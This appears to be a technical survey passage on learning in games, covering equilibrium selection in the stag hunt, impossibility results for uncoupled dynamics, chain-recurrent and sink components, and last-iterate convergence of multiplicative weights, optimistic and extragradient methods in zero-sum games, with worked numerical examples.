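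In the stag hunt, play usually leaves either equilibrium after the same hunter experiments twice in a row. At (Stag, Stag), if one hunter tries Hare twice, the other's payoff drops from 4 to 0 and that hunter becomes discontent. At (Hare, Hare), if one hunter tries Stag twice, the other's payoff rises from 2 to 3, which becomes the new benchmark. When the first hunter returns to Hare, the other's payoff stays below this benchmark and that hunter becomes discontent. Since both equilibria are equally hard to leave, which one is selected depends on where discontent hunters settle.

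Suppose F(u) = 0.2 − 0.04u. Two discontent hunters both accept (Stag, Stag) with probability ε^0.08 and (Hare, Hare) with probability ε^0.24. Ignoring constant factors, play therefore spends ε^0.16 times as long at (Hare, Hare) as at (Stag, Stag). This ratio is about 0.48 at ε = 0.01. Reducing it to 0.01 requires ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and play would then take on the order of 10²⁵ rounds to leave an equilibrium. In this example, the theorem predicts the right equilibrium only when mistakes are so rare that the long-run behavior would take impractically many rounds to appear.

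### When one player does not follow the rule

The guarantee also requires all players to use the same rule. Shah and Marden tested what happens when one player does not, using a related rule from *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011). That rule keeps only the content and discontent moods, and discontent players are again more likely to settle when their payoff is high. In every interdependent game, where each group of players can affect someone outside it, the rule leads to the profile with the highest total payoff, even if that profile is not an equilibrium.

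Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, illustrate their results with a prisoner's dilemma:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both players follow the rule, they learn (A, A), which has the highest total. If the first player always plays A, the second learns to play B, and the total falls from 1 to 0.8. If one player chooses at random in every round, the other is nearly always discontent and plays at random too. The same happens in the stag hunt, with payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the original units, the discontent hunter averages 2.25, while always choosing Hare would yield 2.5.

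In two-player games, a player whose partner always takes the same action still learns a best response to it. With three players, one stubborn player can do more harm. In another of Shah and Marden's examples, the third player always chooses B, and the other two then face these payoffs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.9 |
| **B** | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The first player's payoff no longer depends on the second player's action, so the first player learns B. The players end up at (B, B), where these two get 0.2 in total instead of the 0.9 they would get at (A, B).

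No completely uncoupled rule can avoid this in every game. If the payoff of 0.9 were 0, (B, B) would be the best profile for these two players. The first player would have to choose A in the original game and B in the changed one, but cannot tell the games apart because its payoffs are the same in both.

A selfish player can also exploit the rule. Suppose the first player in the prisoner's dilemma follows any completely uncoupled rule that maximises the total payoff, but treats payoffs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 as 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule then maximises the total calculated from these false payoffs, which is 0.9 at (B, A), 0.8 at (A, B), 0.52 at (A, A) and 0.21 at (B, B), so the players learn (B, A). The first player actually receives 0.8 instead of 0.5. Shah and Marden conclude that, for every such rule, some player in some game has a reason to abandon it.

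A player can manipulate Pradelski and Young's rule in the same way, because exaggerating one's payoffs without changing their order leaves the equilibria unchanged. In the game of opera and football, both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 3. If the second player treats a payoff of 2 as 3, the total at (Football, Football) becomes 4, and the rule selects that equilibrium.

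## Handling games that have no pure equilibrium

Rules that select among pure equilibria do not help in a game that has none. Such a game has at least one mixed equilibrium, but mixed equilibria do not attract nearby play under FTRL. Other rules can reach some mixed equilibria, but each has serious limits.

James Jordan introduced a useful test case in 1993, a three-player game in which each player chooses Heads or Tails. Player 1 gets 1 for differing from player 2, player 2 for differing from player 3, and player 3 for differing from player 1. A player who matches gets 0. With only two choices, the three players cannot all differ from one another, so at least one always matches and would gain by switching, which means the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses Heads with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/2.

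### Why smooth uncoupled learning misses some equilibria

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies players whose mixed strategies change smoothly over time. The players are uncoupled, meaning that the rate at which each player's strategy changes depends only on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function. Convergence here means that play reaches the equilibrium from every starting point and that small deviations from it shrink exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no such dynamics converge in every game with a unique equilibrium, even among games whose payoffs are very close to those of Jordan's game.

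Suppose such a dynamic existed, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the players' probabilities of Heads. Suppose also that we change only player 3's payoffs, so that player 3 gets 1.5 instead of 1 for choosing Heads when player 1 chooses Tails. Player 3 is then indifferent when 1.5(1 − x₁) = x₁, so the equilibrium moves to (0.6, 1/2, 1/2). The dynamic must rest there, so x₁ does not change. Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so x₁ must also stay constant at (0.6, 1/2, 1/2) in Jordan's original game. The same argument works for every x₁ near 1/2. Near the equilibrium, a player's own deviation therefore has no direct effect on how that player's strategy changes.

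Small deviations w from equilibrium follow dw/dt = Jw, where J is the matrix of derivatives. Every diagonal entry of J is zero, so the eigenvalues of J add up to zero. If all deviations died out, every eigenvalue would have a negative real part and the sum would be negative. Some deviations therefore do not die out.

For example, suppose each player i raises its probability of Heads, xᵢ, at half the payoff advantage of Heads over Tails. Then dx₁/dt = 1/2 − x₂, dx₂/dt = 1/2 − x₃ and dx₃/dt = 1/2 − x₁. This system has eigenvalues −1 and about 0.5 ± 0.87i. Deviations from the equilibrium shrink if all three players deviate equally, but any other deviation eventually grows by a factor of about 1.65 per unit of time.

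The proof does not depend on whether players try to raise their payoffs. When players have infinitely many actions, the problem can also arise with pure equilibria. In Hart and Mas-Colell's other example, two players each choose a point in a disc, and each wants to match a transformed copy of the other's point. Near the centre, the transformation doubles a point's distance from the centre. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the centre, and the theorem applies even though this equilibrium is pure and strict.

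Some families of games allow convergence, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. In these families, a player can infer something about the other player's payoffs from its own.

### Forecasts and random search

The argument applies to players that react only to current strategies. In higher-order learning, a player also keeps auxiliary variables, such as a moving average of each action's recent payoffs. The gap between an action's current payoff and this average indicates a trend, so the player can react to a forecast of the payoff.

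If each player in Jordan's game estimates the current trend accurately and extends it one unit of time ahead, all small deviations shrink like e^(−t/2), even though no player knows the others' payoffs. The auxiliary variables add negative entries to the diagonal of the enlarged matrix, so its eigenvalues no longer have to add up to zero.

Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that a rule of this type exists for every isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their actions. The rule converges from nearby starting points, even if the payoffs change slightly. But every such rule fails in some other game with a unique equilibrium. With the one-unit forecast, multiplying all payoffs in Jordan's game by 0.4 makes deviations grow again, because the players react more weakly to the trend.

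Toonsi and Shamma show that a learner can reach the mixed equilibrium of a two-by-two coordination game, such as the stag hunt, only if its internal variables are unstable, meaning that a small disturbance in them would grow even if payoffs stayed constant. They consider such rules unsuitable as models of learning.

Another approach is for players to experiment at random. In *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) summarise earlier work in which players with finite memory who do this can bring play close to an equilibrium in every finite game. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that play under an early rule of this type is near equilibrium most of the time but keeps leaving it.

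### Whether any dynamic can always converge

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that even a dynamic designed with full knowledge of the game, which uncoupled players lack, cannot always converge to Nash equilibria if convergence is defined strictly enough.

The definition uses chain recurrence. A point is chain recurrent if the dynamic can bring play back to it when we allow arbitrarily small jumps along the way. The theorem shows that some games have no dynamic whose chain-recurrent points are exactly the equilibria. In these games, under any dynamic, players starting from some points cycle, settle at a point that is not an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

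The preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) explains the proof using Kohlberg and Mertens's three-by-three variant of rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments. If play from everywhere converged uniformly to the loop, the loop and the whole strategy space would have the same Conley index, a topological measure. Their indices differ because the loop goes around a hole and the strategy space has none. Some points must therefore stay away from the loop.

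This game is degenerate, meaning it has a continuum of equilibria only because of coincidences among its payoffs. Almost all games are nondegenerate. The notion of convergence is also demanding, since play must settle on the loop as a whole. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that a dynamic that always heads straight for one chosen equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, even in this game. The theorem also covers only deterministic, memoryless dynamics.

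The preprint extends the result to approximate equilibria. With payoffs between 0 and 1, there is a positive-measure set of games in which no dynamic converges, in the same strict sense, to the strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. The method works for ε up to about 0.09.

### The cost of computing each step

A dynamic that moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium converges to it in every game. Biggar and colleagues also construct a dynamic for non-degenerate games, and this one can have several stable equilibria. For example, let x and y be the probabilities that each hunter plays Stag in the stag hunt. The line x + y = 4/3 passes through the mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 2/3), and play that starts on the line moves to that equilibrium. Play that starts on either side moves towards the pure equilibrium on that side, with a correction near the line to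 keep the motion continuous.

Computing a step of either dynamic apparently requires already knowing the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues call a dynamic locally tractable if the work for one step grows polynomially with the size of the game. They conjecture that if a locally tractable dynamic converges to an equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium.

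Their evidence starts with the two known dynamics. The first moves towards a chosen equilibrium, so one step reveals a line that contains it. Biggar and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding the equilibria on a given line, so if the step were tractable, P would equal PPAD. In the second, a step from a random point aims exactly at an equilibrium if the game has only one, and almost never does otherwise. If this step were tractable, it would reveal whether a game has several equilibria, which is NP-hard to decide, so randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP efficiently.

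A convergent dynamic may have a measure of progress that changes in the same direction at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If both the step and the measure were tractable, PPAD would equal its subclass CLS, but researchers widely believe that the two differ.

The general conjecture is harder, because a dynamic whose steps are easy to compute might still need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues show that, unless P = PPAD, one cannot prove the conjecture by querying the dynamic for its next step at well-chosen points and computing an equilibrium from the results. For any efficient sequence of queries, there is a game and a convergent dynamic whose results the querying algorithm could have computed on its own. This dynamic takes tiny, uninformative steps near the queried points and moves toward an equilibrium everywhere else.

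In a small game, one can compute a mixed equilibrium directly and program the players to use it. The conjecture matters for large games, where learning was supposed to replace that computation.

### Mixed equilibria that smoothed best responses can reach

Smoothed best-response dynamics can settle close to some mixed equilibria, which So and Ma show are collectively rational. A player's own contribution to the result is its payoff minus what its equilibrium strategy would have earned against the same opponents. An equilibrium is collectively rational in So and Ma's sense if no joint deviation makes this contribution positive for every player.

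If both hunters switch from the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium to Stag, each gets 4, while the equilibrium strategy would earn 3⅔ against Stag. The remainder, which is the difference between these payoffs, is 1/3 for both hunters, so the equilibrium is not collectively rational. In matching pennies, one player's remainder is always the negative of the other's, so the mixed equilibrium is collectively rational.

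An equilibrium passes So and Ma's stability test if small deviations only rotate around it, however the players weight the directions in which they improve. With two players and two actions each, we calculate how fast each player's advantage from the first action grows with the other's probability of choosing their first action, and the two rates must have opposite signs. They are 3 and 3 in the stag hunt, which fails, and 4 and −4 in matching pennies, which passes.

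If the test holds throughout a neighbourhood of an equilibrium, the equilibrium is collectively rational with respect to small deviations. Smoothed best responses can then approach it as closely as desired, with an error of order 1/√T after T rounds. If the test fails at the equilibrium itself, some forms of smoothing cannot get arbitrarily close to it, whatever the learning rate.

A collectively rational equilibrium can still fail the test, as the one in Jordan's game does. Player 1's remainder is positive only if players 1 and 2 deviate in opposite directions, player 2's only if players 2 and 3 do, and player 3's only if players 3 and 1 do. All three pairs cannot deviate in opposite directions at once, so the equilibrium is collectively rational. Conversely, a strict equilibrium can attract play without being collectively rational. In the Stag Hunt, (Hare, Hare) attracts play although both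 hunters would gain by switching to Stag together.

### Chain-recurrent sets as the target

One can take wherever ordinary learning rules end up as the target, instead of looking for a rule that reaches equilibrium. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposed the chain-recurrent set as this target. Charles Conley had proved in the 1970s that every dynamical system converges to its chain-recurrent set. In *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras explain chain recurrence using rounding errors. A point is chain recurrent if someone who controls the computer's rounding could make play return to it, however precise the computer.

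In matching pennies, the replicator dynamic keeps the product p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) constant, where p and q are the players' probabilities of heads. If the players start at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the product stays at 0.0225, so they circle the equilibrium, where the product is 0.0625, and never reach it. Tiny jumps can carry play from one orbit to the next, so every pair of strategies is chain recurrent. The prediction is that play can return to any of them.

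The chain-recurrent set can also include points that play leaves after a small disturbance, such as the equilibrium of Jordan's game. Papadimitriou and Piliouras therefore focus on sink chain components, the connected parts of the set that play cannot leave even with tiny jumps. Biggar and Shames proved that sink chain components always exist under the replicator dynamic in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022).

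### Sink components of the response graph

Sink chain components are hard to compute, but they can be approximated by the sink components of the better-response graph, which this literature calls the response graph or preference graph. A sink component is a set of profiles that all have paths to each other, with no arrow leaving the set. Every game has at least one, and a computer can find them all quickly from the payoff table. In a game without payoff ties, each pure equilibrium is a sink component by itself, and if the game is also weakly acyclic, it has no other sink components. Biggar and Shames show that every sink chain component of the replicator dynamic contains a sink component and all mixed strategies that use only its profiles.

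The table gives the predictions for three games with best-response cycles. The last is the earlier game in which each player gets a payoff of 9 at (T, L) and the actions M, B, C and R form a version of matching pennies.

| Game | Sink components | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | all four profiles | play can return to any mixture |
| Jordan's game | the six profiles in which the players do not all choose the same | play goes round the six in a fixed order |
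| Game with (T, L) | (T, L); the four profiles of M, B, C and R | play settles at (T, L) or keeps moving among the four |

Jordan's game has a cycle of six profiles, and at each one exactly one player can gain by switching, so the order of play is fixed. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that if a sink component is a single cycle, the cycle attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamic, whatever the sizes of the payoff differences. At every profile of the cycle in Jordan's game, two of the three players get 1, so each player averages 2/3, more than the 1/2 they get in equilibrium.

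The sink component does not show how long play stays at each profile. Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggest a random walk along the arrows, which in Jordan's game would visit all six profiles in the component equally often. But under fictitious play, each stay lasts as long as the previous two combined. Stays eventually grow by a factor of about 1.62 each time, so the frequencies of play never settle.

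### When the response graph is not enough

Biggar and Shames conjectured that sink components and sink chain components correspond one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved this in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*. One of their examples is a two-player game with two sink components but only one attractor under the replicator dynamic.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, give a game with only three players and two actions each, whose sink component contains seven of the eight profiles. When two of the players randomise about evenly, the third gains on average by switching, although the switch sometimes produces the eighth profile. Under FTRL, play that starts near the mixtures of the seven profiles can therefore drift away from them. They also give four games with the same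 graph, differing in a single payoff, in which play converges to different parts of the strategy space.

They give a condition on the payoffs that rules out such failures. For any profile inside the set and any profile outside it, the condition uses the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone to their action in the outside profile. In a game without ties, if this sum is never positive, the mixtures that use only profiles in the set attract nearby play under the replicator dynamic. At (Heads, Heads, Tails) in Jordan's game, moving towards three Heads lowers player 3's payoff by 1. Moving towards three Tails raises player 1's payoff by 1 and lowers player 2's by 1, so the sum is 0. By symmetry, the condition holds at all six profiles.

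Biggar and colleagues propose describing the outcome of a game with several attractors by how often play ends at each one, given a distribution of starting points. They conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can list the attractors of the replicator dynamic in any game.

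## Learning mixed maximin strategies in two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, a pair of mixed maximin strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and most large zero-sum games have no pure equilibrium. When both players use no-regret rules, their average strategies approach such a mixed pair. Their current strategies usually do not approach one unless the players change the learning rule.

### Low regret makes average strategies nearly maximin

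Let h(x, y) be the row player's expected payoff, which the column player pays. Suppose the players use strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T, with averages x̄ and ȳ. Their external regrets are

R₁ = max over a of the sum over t of h(a, yₜ), minus the sum of h(xₜ, yₜ),

R₂ = the sum of h(xₜ, yₜ), minus the min over b of the sum over t of h(xₜ, b).

When we add them, the payoffs h(xₜ, yₜ) cancel. Since h is linear in each player's strategy, the sum of h(a, yₜ) is T · h(a, ȳ), and likewise for the column player. Therefore

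(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over a of h(a, ȳ) − min over b of h(x̄, b),

and the right-hand side is the duality gap of the average strategies. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, credit this link between regret and the gap to Freund and Schapire (1999).

After three rounds of the four-round cycle in matching pennies, the row player would have earned 0.8 more by always choosing tails, and the column player has no regret, so the gap of the averages is 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. If both players use multiplicative weights with two actions for 10,000 rounds, each player's regret is at most 167. The gap is therefore at most 0.033, and each player's average strategy guarantees a payoff within 0.033 of the value of the game.

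Both players need low regret to guarantee that their average strategies are close to maximin strategies. If the column player in matching pennies always shows heads, a no-regret row player learns to show heads too and wins almost every round. The row player's average strategy is then nearly pure, and a better opponent could exploit it.

Fictitious play needs a separate proof, because a player who uses it can have high regret. Julia Robinson gave one in 1951, by induction on the number of actions. Each row has a running total, the payoff it would have earned so far against the column player's actual choices. Each column also has one, the loss it would have incurred so far against the row player's actual choices. After t rounds, the highest row total minus the lowest column total is t times the duality gap of the players' action frequencies. Let G be this difference and c the largest absolute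 value of any payoff. The proof divides play into long blocks of B rounds.

Suppose every action of both players is a best response at some moment during a block. Then each row's total is the highest at some moment in the block. Totals change by at most c per round, so at the end of the block all row totals are within 2cB of each other, and so are all column totals. If we weight each total by how often its player has used that action, the row totals and the column totals have the same average, t · h(x̄, ȳ). The lowest row total is therefore at most the highest column total, and G is at most 4cB.

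If some action is never a best response during a block, nobody plays it, and play in that block is fictitious play in a smaller game. By the induction assumption, G then grows by at most εB, for any chosen ε > 0, if B is large enough. Adding up the growth since the last block in which every action was a best response shows that G is at most 6cB + εt in round t. Dividing by t shows that the gap eventually falls to about ε or below. The proof gives only a weak bound on the speed of convergence, and Daskalakis and Pan's example confirms that it can be very slow.

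### Why current strategies circle the equilibrium

Suppose that the game has an equilibrium (x*, y*) in which both players use all their actions. We can measure how far the current strategies are from it by

D = the sum over a of x*(a) · log(x*(a)/x(a)), plus the same sum for y* and y.

Under the replicator dynamic, the row player's part of D changes at the rate h(x, y) − h(x*, y) and the column player's part at the rate h(x, y*) − h(x, y), so D changes at the rate h(x, y*) − h(x*, y). If both equilibrium strategies use every action, each gives the opponent the same payoff for all actions, so both terms equal the value of the game and D stays constant. In matching pennies, D depends only on the product p(1 − p) · q(1 − q), where p and q are the players' probabilities of heads, so that product never changes.

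Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved the corresponding result for all continuous-time FTRL, even if the players use different regularizers. D is constant, so the differences between a player's scores stay bounded. FTRL also preserves volume in the space of scores, so Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that play returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting point, infinitely often. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares D to the conserved energy of a physical system, such as a planet orbiting without friction.

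Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that these players' average regret still falls like 1/t in continuous time, so their average strategies converge quickly while play keeps cycling.

If no equilibrium uses every action, D falls until play uses only the actions that appear in some equilibrium, and play then circles among those actions. Apart from special starting points, current strategies therefore converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure, as in the earlier game with a saddle point at (Top, Left).

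### Why multiplicative weights moves outward

Learners who update in discrete rounds do worse than circle. In one round of multiplicative weights, the row player's part of D changes by

log(the sum over a of x(a) · e^(ηv(a))) − η · h(x*, y),

where v(a) is the payoff of row a against y. The first term is at least η · h(x, y), because the exponential function is convex. The same inequality holds for the column player, so D rises by at least η · [h(x, y*) − h(x*, y)], which is zero. The inequality is strict unless all of each player's actions pay the same, and that happens only at an equilibrium.

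In matching pennies, each round multiplies the row player's odds of heads by e^(η(4q − 2)) and the column player's by e^(−η(4p − 2)). Suppose that η = 0.5 and that play starts at p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. The row player's odds stay at 9, because heads and tails pay the same against a fair coin. The column player's odds fall from 1 to e^(−0.8) = 0.449, a probability of 0.310. Continuing in this way gives:

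| Round | Row: probability of heads | Column: probability of heads | p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.310 | 0.0193 |
| 3 | 0.860 | 0.168 | 0.0168 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.089 | 0.0149 |
| 6 | 0.364 | 0.047 | 0.0104 |
| 9 | 0.042 | 0.217 | 0.0068 |
| 12 | 0.027 | 0.824 | 0.0038 |

The product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium and falls towards zero as play approaches the edge of the square, where at least one player's strategy is pure. A smaller η slows this drift but does not reverse it.

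Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from such equilibria and towards the boundary, even when players have different or decreasing learning rates. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved this independently for every constant learning rate. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), strategies also tend towards the boundary when players update on sampled actions instead of expected payoffs.

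Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, let each player's strategy depend on the previous round's actions. In two-action zero-sum games without a pure equilibrium, players ignore those actions in the only equilibrium. The replicator dynamic circles this equilibrium when players have no memory, but moves away from it when they remember the previous round.

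### Responding to where the opponent is going

Plain learners move outward because they respond to strategies that their opponents are about to change. If each player could instead respond to the opponent's next strategy, a round run backwards would be an ordinary round of multiplicative weights with a negative learning rate. The inequality above also holds for negative rates, so D would rise when the round is run backwards and therefore fall when it is run forwards.

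Players cannot see the next strategy, but they can estimate it. In the extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, both players first take a trial step. They then return to their starting point and take the real step, using the payoffs from the trial point. If v(y) lists the payoffs of the rows against y, and w(x) those of the columns against x, the update is

x′ = Π[x + ηv(y)], y′ = Π[y + ηw(x)],

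new x = Π[x + ηv(y′)], new y = Π[y + ηw(x′)],

where Π replaces a point with the nearest mixed strategy. In matching pennies with η = 0.25, play that starts at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 has its trial point at (0.8, 0.35). Plain gradient steps would stop there, and the distance to equilibrium would rise from 0.30 to 0.34. The extragradient step ends at (0.725, 0.35), which reduces the distance to 0.27.

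Optimistic methods avoid the trial step by using the last payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. The optimistic gradient method, which dates back to Popov (1980), keeps a base strategy x̂ and plays a step ahead of it:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = Π[x̂ₜ + ηvₜ], xₜ₊₁ = Π[x̂ₜ₊₁ + ηvₜ].

Optimistic multiplicative weights does the same with odds, which amounts to making xₜ₊₁(a) proportional to

xₜ(a) · e^(η(2vₜ(a) − vₜ₋₁(a))).

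If we repeat the matching pennies run with this rule, and the first round uses its own payoffs as the previous ones, we get:

| Round | Row: probability of heads | Column: probability of heads | p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.310 | 0.0193 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 0.168 | 0.0217 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.116 | 0.0241 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.218 | 0.0321 |
| 9 | 0.297 | 0.702 | 0.0437 |
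| 12 | 0.668 | 0.596 | 0.0534 |

After the second round, play spirals inwards, but the duality gap is a poor short-run guide to this progress. It rises from 0.80 in round 1 to 1.06 in round 6, then falls to 0.53 in round 12. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, found that the gap can also rise under the extragradient method. Their proof instead uses the tangent residual, which never rises under that method. The tangent residual is the size of the payoff gradient after removing the directions that the edges of the strategy space block.

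### Last-iterate rates with full information

*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) shows that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in the last iterate, but its theorem requires a unique equilibrium and an extremely small learning rate, and gives no explicit convergence rate. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) removes the restriction on the learning rate and proves a geometric rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves convergence without assuming uniqueness, but also gives no rate. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves a geometric rate without assuming uniqueness for optimistic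 FTRL with several regularizers, including entropy.

| Method | Last-iterate rate | Conditions in matrix games |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic gradient | geometric (Wei and colleagues), and 1/√T in the worst case (Cai and colleagues) | small constant learning rate |
| Extragradient | 1/√T in the worst case (Cai and colleagues) | small constant learning rate |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | geometric (Wei and colleagues) | unique equilibrium |
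| Optimistic multiplicative weights | none given (Orabona) | small enough constant learning rate |
| Optimistic FTRL | geometric (Lazarsfeld and colleagues) | some equilibrium uses every action; small constant learning rate |

The geometric rates can be misleading because their factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1. Cai and colleagues point out that the number of rounds before a geometric rate overtakes 1/√T may be exponential in the number of actions. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 1/√T as the best known rate that applies to all matrix games, but this is out of date, since Hait and colleagues report that other methods reach 1/T. It remains open whether a geometric rate can depend only on the number of actions.

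Lazarsfeld and colleagues' result also covers harmonic games with any number of players. A game is harmonic if, at every action profile, a suitably weighted sum of all the gains and losses from unilateral switches is zero. In matching pennies, for instance, at every action profile one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also determine which equilibrium each starting point leads to when there are several. They prove that plain FTRL moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic games where payoffs are sums of two-player games.

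The extragradient method needs payoffs at two points per round, and it is not a no-regret rule, since its regret against a hostile opponent can grow in proportion to time. The optimistic methods need payoffs at only one point per round and keep the no-regret guarantee. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, the optimistic gradient method was generally faster than optimistic multiplicative weights. Fasoulakis and colleagues tested a version of multiplicative weights that takes a very large trial step, almost a best response, and then a small real step. It matched or beat the optimistic gradient method but, like extragradient, is not a no-regret rule.

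### Adding a penalty to the game

A third repair changes the game itself. Each player receives a small bonus for randomising, such as τ times the entropy of their strategy, where τ > 0. The changed game has exactly one equilibrium, and the bonus pulls play inwards. For multiplicative weights, xₜ₊₁(a) becomes proportional to

xₜ(a)^(1 − ητ) · e^(ηvₜ(a)).

Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, with step size η = 0.1, each round of the unregularized update multiplies the size of the players' log-odds by about 1.005, so play moves away from equilibrium. With regularization of strength τ = 0.2, the factor is about 0.985, so play converges.

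However, the changed game usually has a slightly different equilibrium. At that equilibrium, neither player can gain more in the original game than the bonus they would give up, which is at most τ log k for a player with k actions. With two actions each, the duality gap is therefore at most 0.28 for τ = 0.2 and 0.014 for τ = 0.01. A large τ gives fast convergence to an inaccurate answer, so the players must either lower τ over time or choose it to suit the planned number of rounds.

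### When players see only their own payoffs

Penalties are especially useful with bandit feedback, when each player sees only the noisy payoff of the action they took. Standard no-regret algorithms for this setting still shrink the gap of the average strategies at a rate of t^(−1/2). But Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Harder Path* that if the players do not see each other's actions, the expected gap of the current strategies cannot shrink faster than about t^(−1/3), nor its root mean square faster than about t^(−1/4).

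Their proof uses a game in which the row player pays 1 or 0, with these probabilities of having to pay:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| **Bottom** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For every ε, the column player's maximin strategy is to play each column with probability 1/2. The row player's maximin strategy is to play Top with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.59 for ε = 0.05 and 0.43 for ε = −0.05, so the row player has to learn ε. But when the column player plays its maximin strategy, both rows have an expected loss of 1/2 for every ε, so the row player learns nothing about ε.

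If the column player chooses Left with probability 1/2 + δ, the average cost of Top contains the term −2δε. The row player needs on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds to detect this term in noisy payments. If the column player must keep the probability of Left within about ε of 1/2 in every round, this is on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, or 160,000 for ε = 0.05. If only the expected gap must be small, the column player can deviate widely in a share ε of the rounds, which reduces the number to the order of 1/ε³, or 8,000. With wide deviations in every round, the number would be on the order of 1/ε², or 400.

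In 2025, Fiegel and colleagues matched these limits with two types of algorithm. The first requires the players to share a random number so that they explore in the same rounds. The second adds an entropy penalty proportional to T^(−1/4), and its guarantee holds only near a final round T that the players choose in advance. Restarting it with longer and longer horizons removes this restriction but again requires a shared random number.

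*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both drawbacks. It uses the log-barrier penalty, −Σ log x(a), with a weight that falls like t^(−1/4) up to a logarithm. Estimating payoffs by dividing by the probability of the chosen action gives huge estimates for rare actions. Under the log-barrier, an action's probability responds to a change in its estimated payoff in proportion to the square of that probability, which cancels the effect of the division. With high probability, the gap then shrinks like t^(−1/4), up to logarithms, in all rounds at once.

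### Why seeing the opponent's action helps

A player who sees the opponent's action knows which cell of the payoff table produced each payoff. In the game above, the row player can therefore collect separate samples of (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) while the column player keeps tossing a fair coin, so neither player has to leave the equilibrium to provide information. After t rounds, the row player can estimate ε to within about 1/√t and compute a strategy that is about equally accurate.

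This simple method works only if the players use every action often enough, and an equilibrium may not use some of them. Hait and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which the row player pays:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | −ε |
| **3** | 0 | ε | 0 |

The gap at (3, 3) is 2ε, but to learn ε the players must sample (2, 3) or (3, 2), where the gap is more than 1. If they mix some uniform exploration into their best guess, the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/4). The proposed algorithm instead estimates the whole table and solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, which gives actions that look worse smaller but nonzero probabilities. It updates the strategies only about log t times in t rounds, and its gap shrinks like t^(−1/2).

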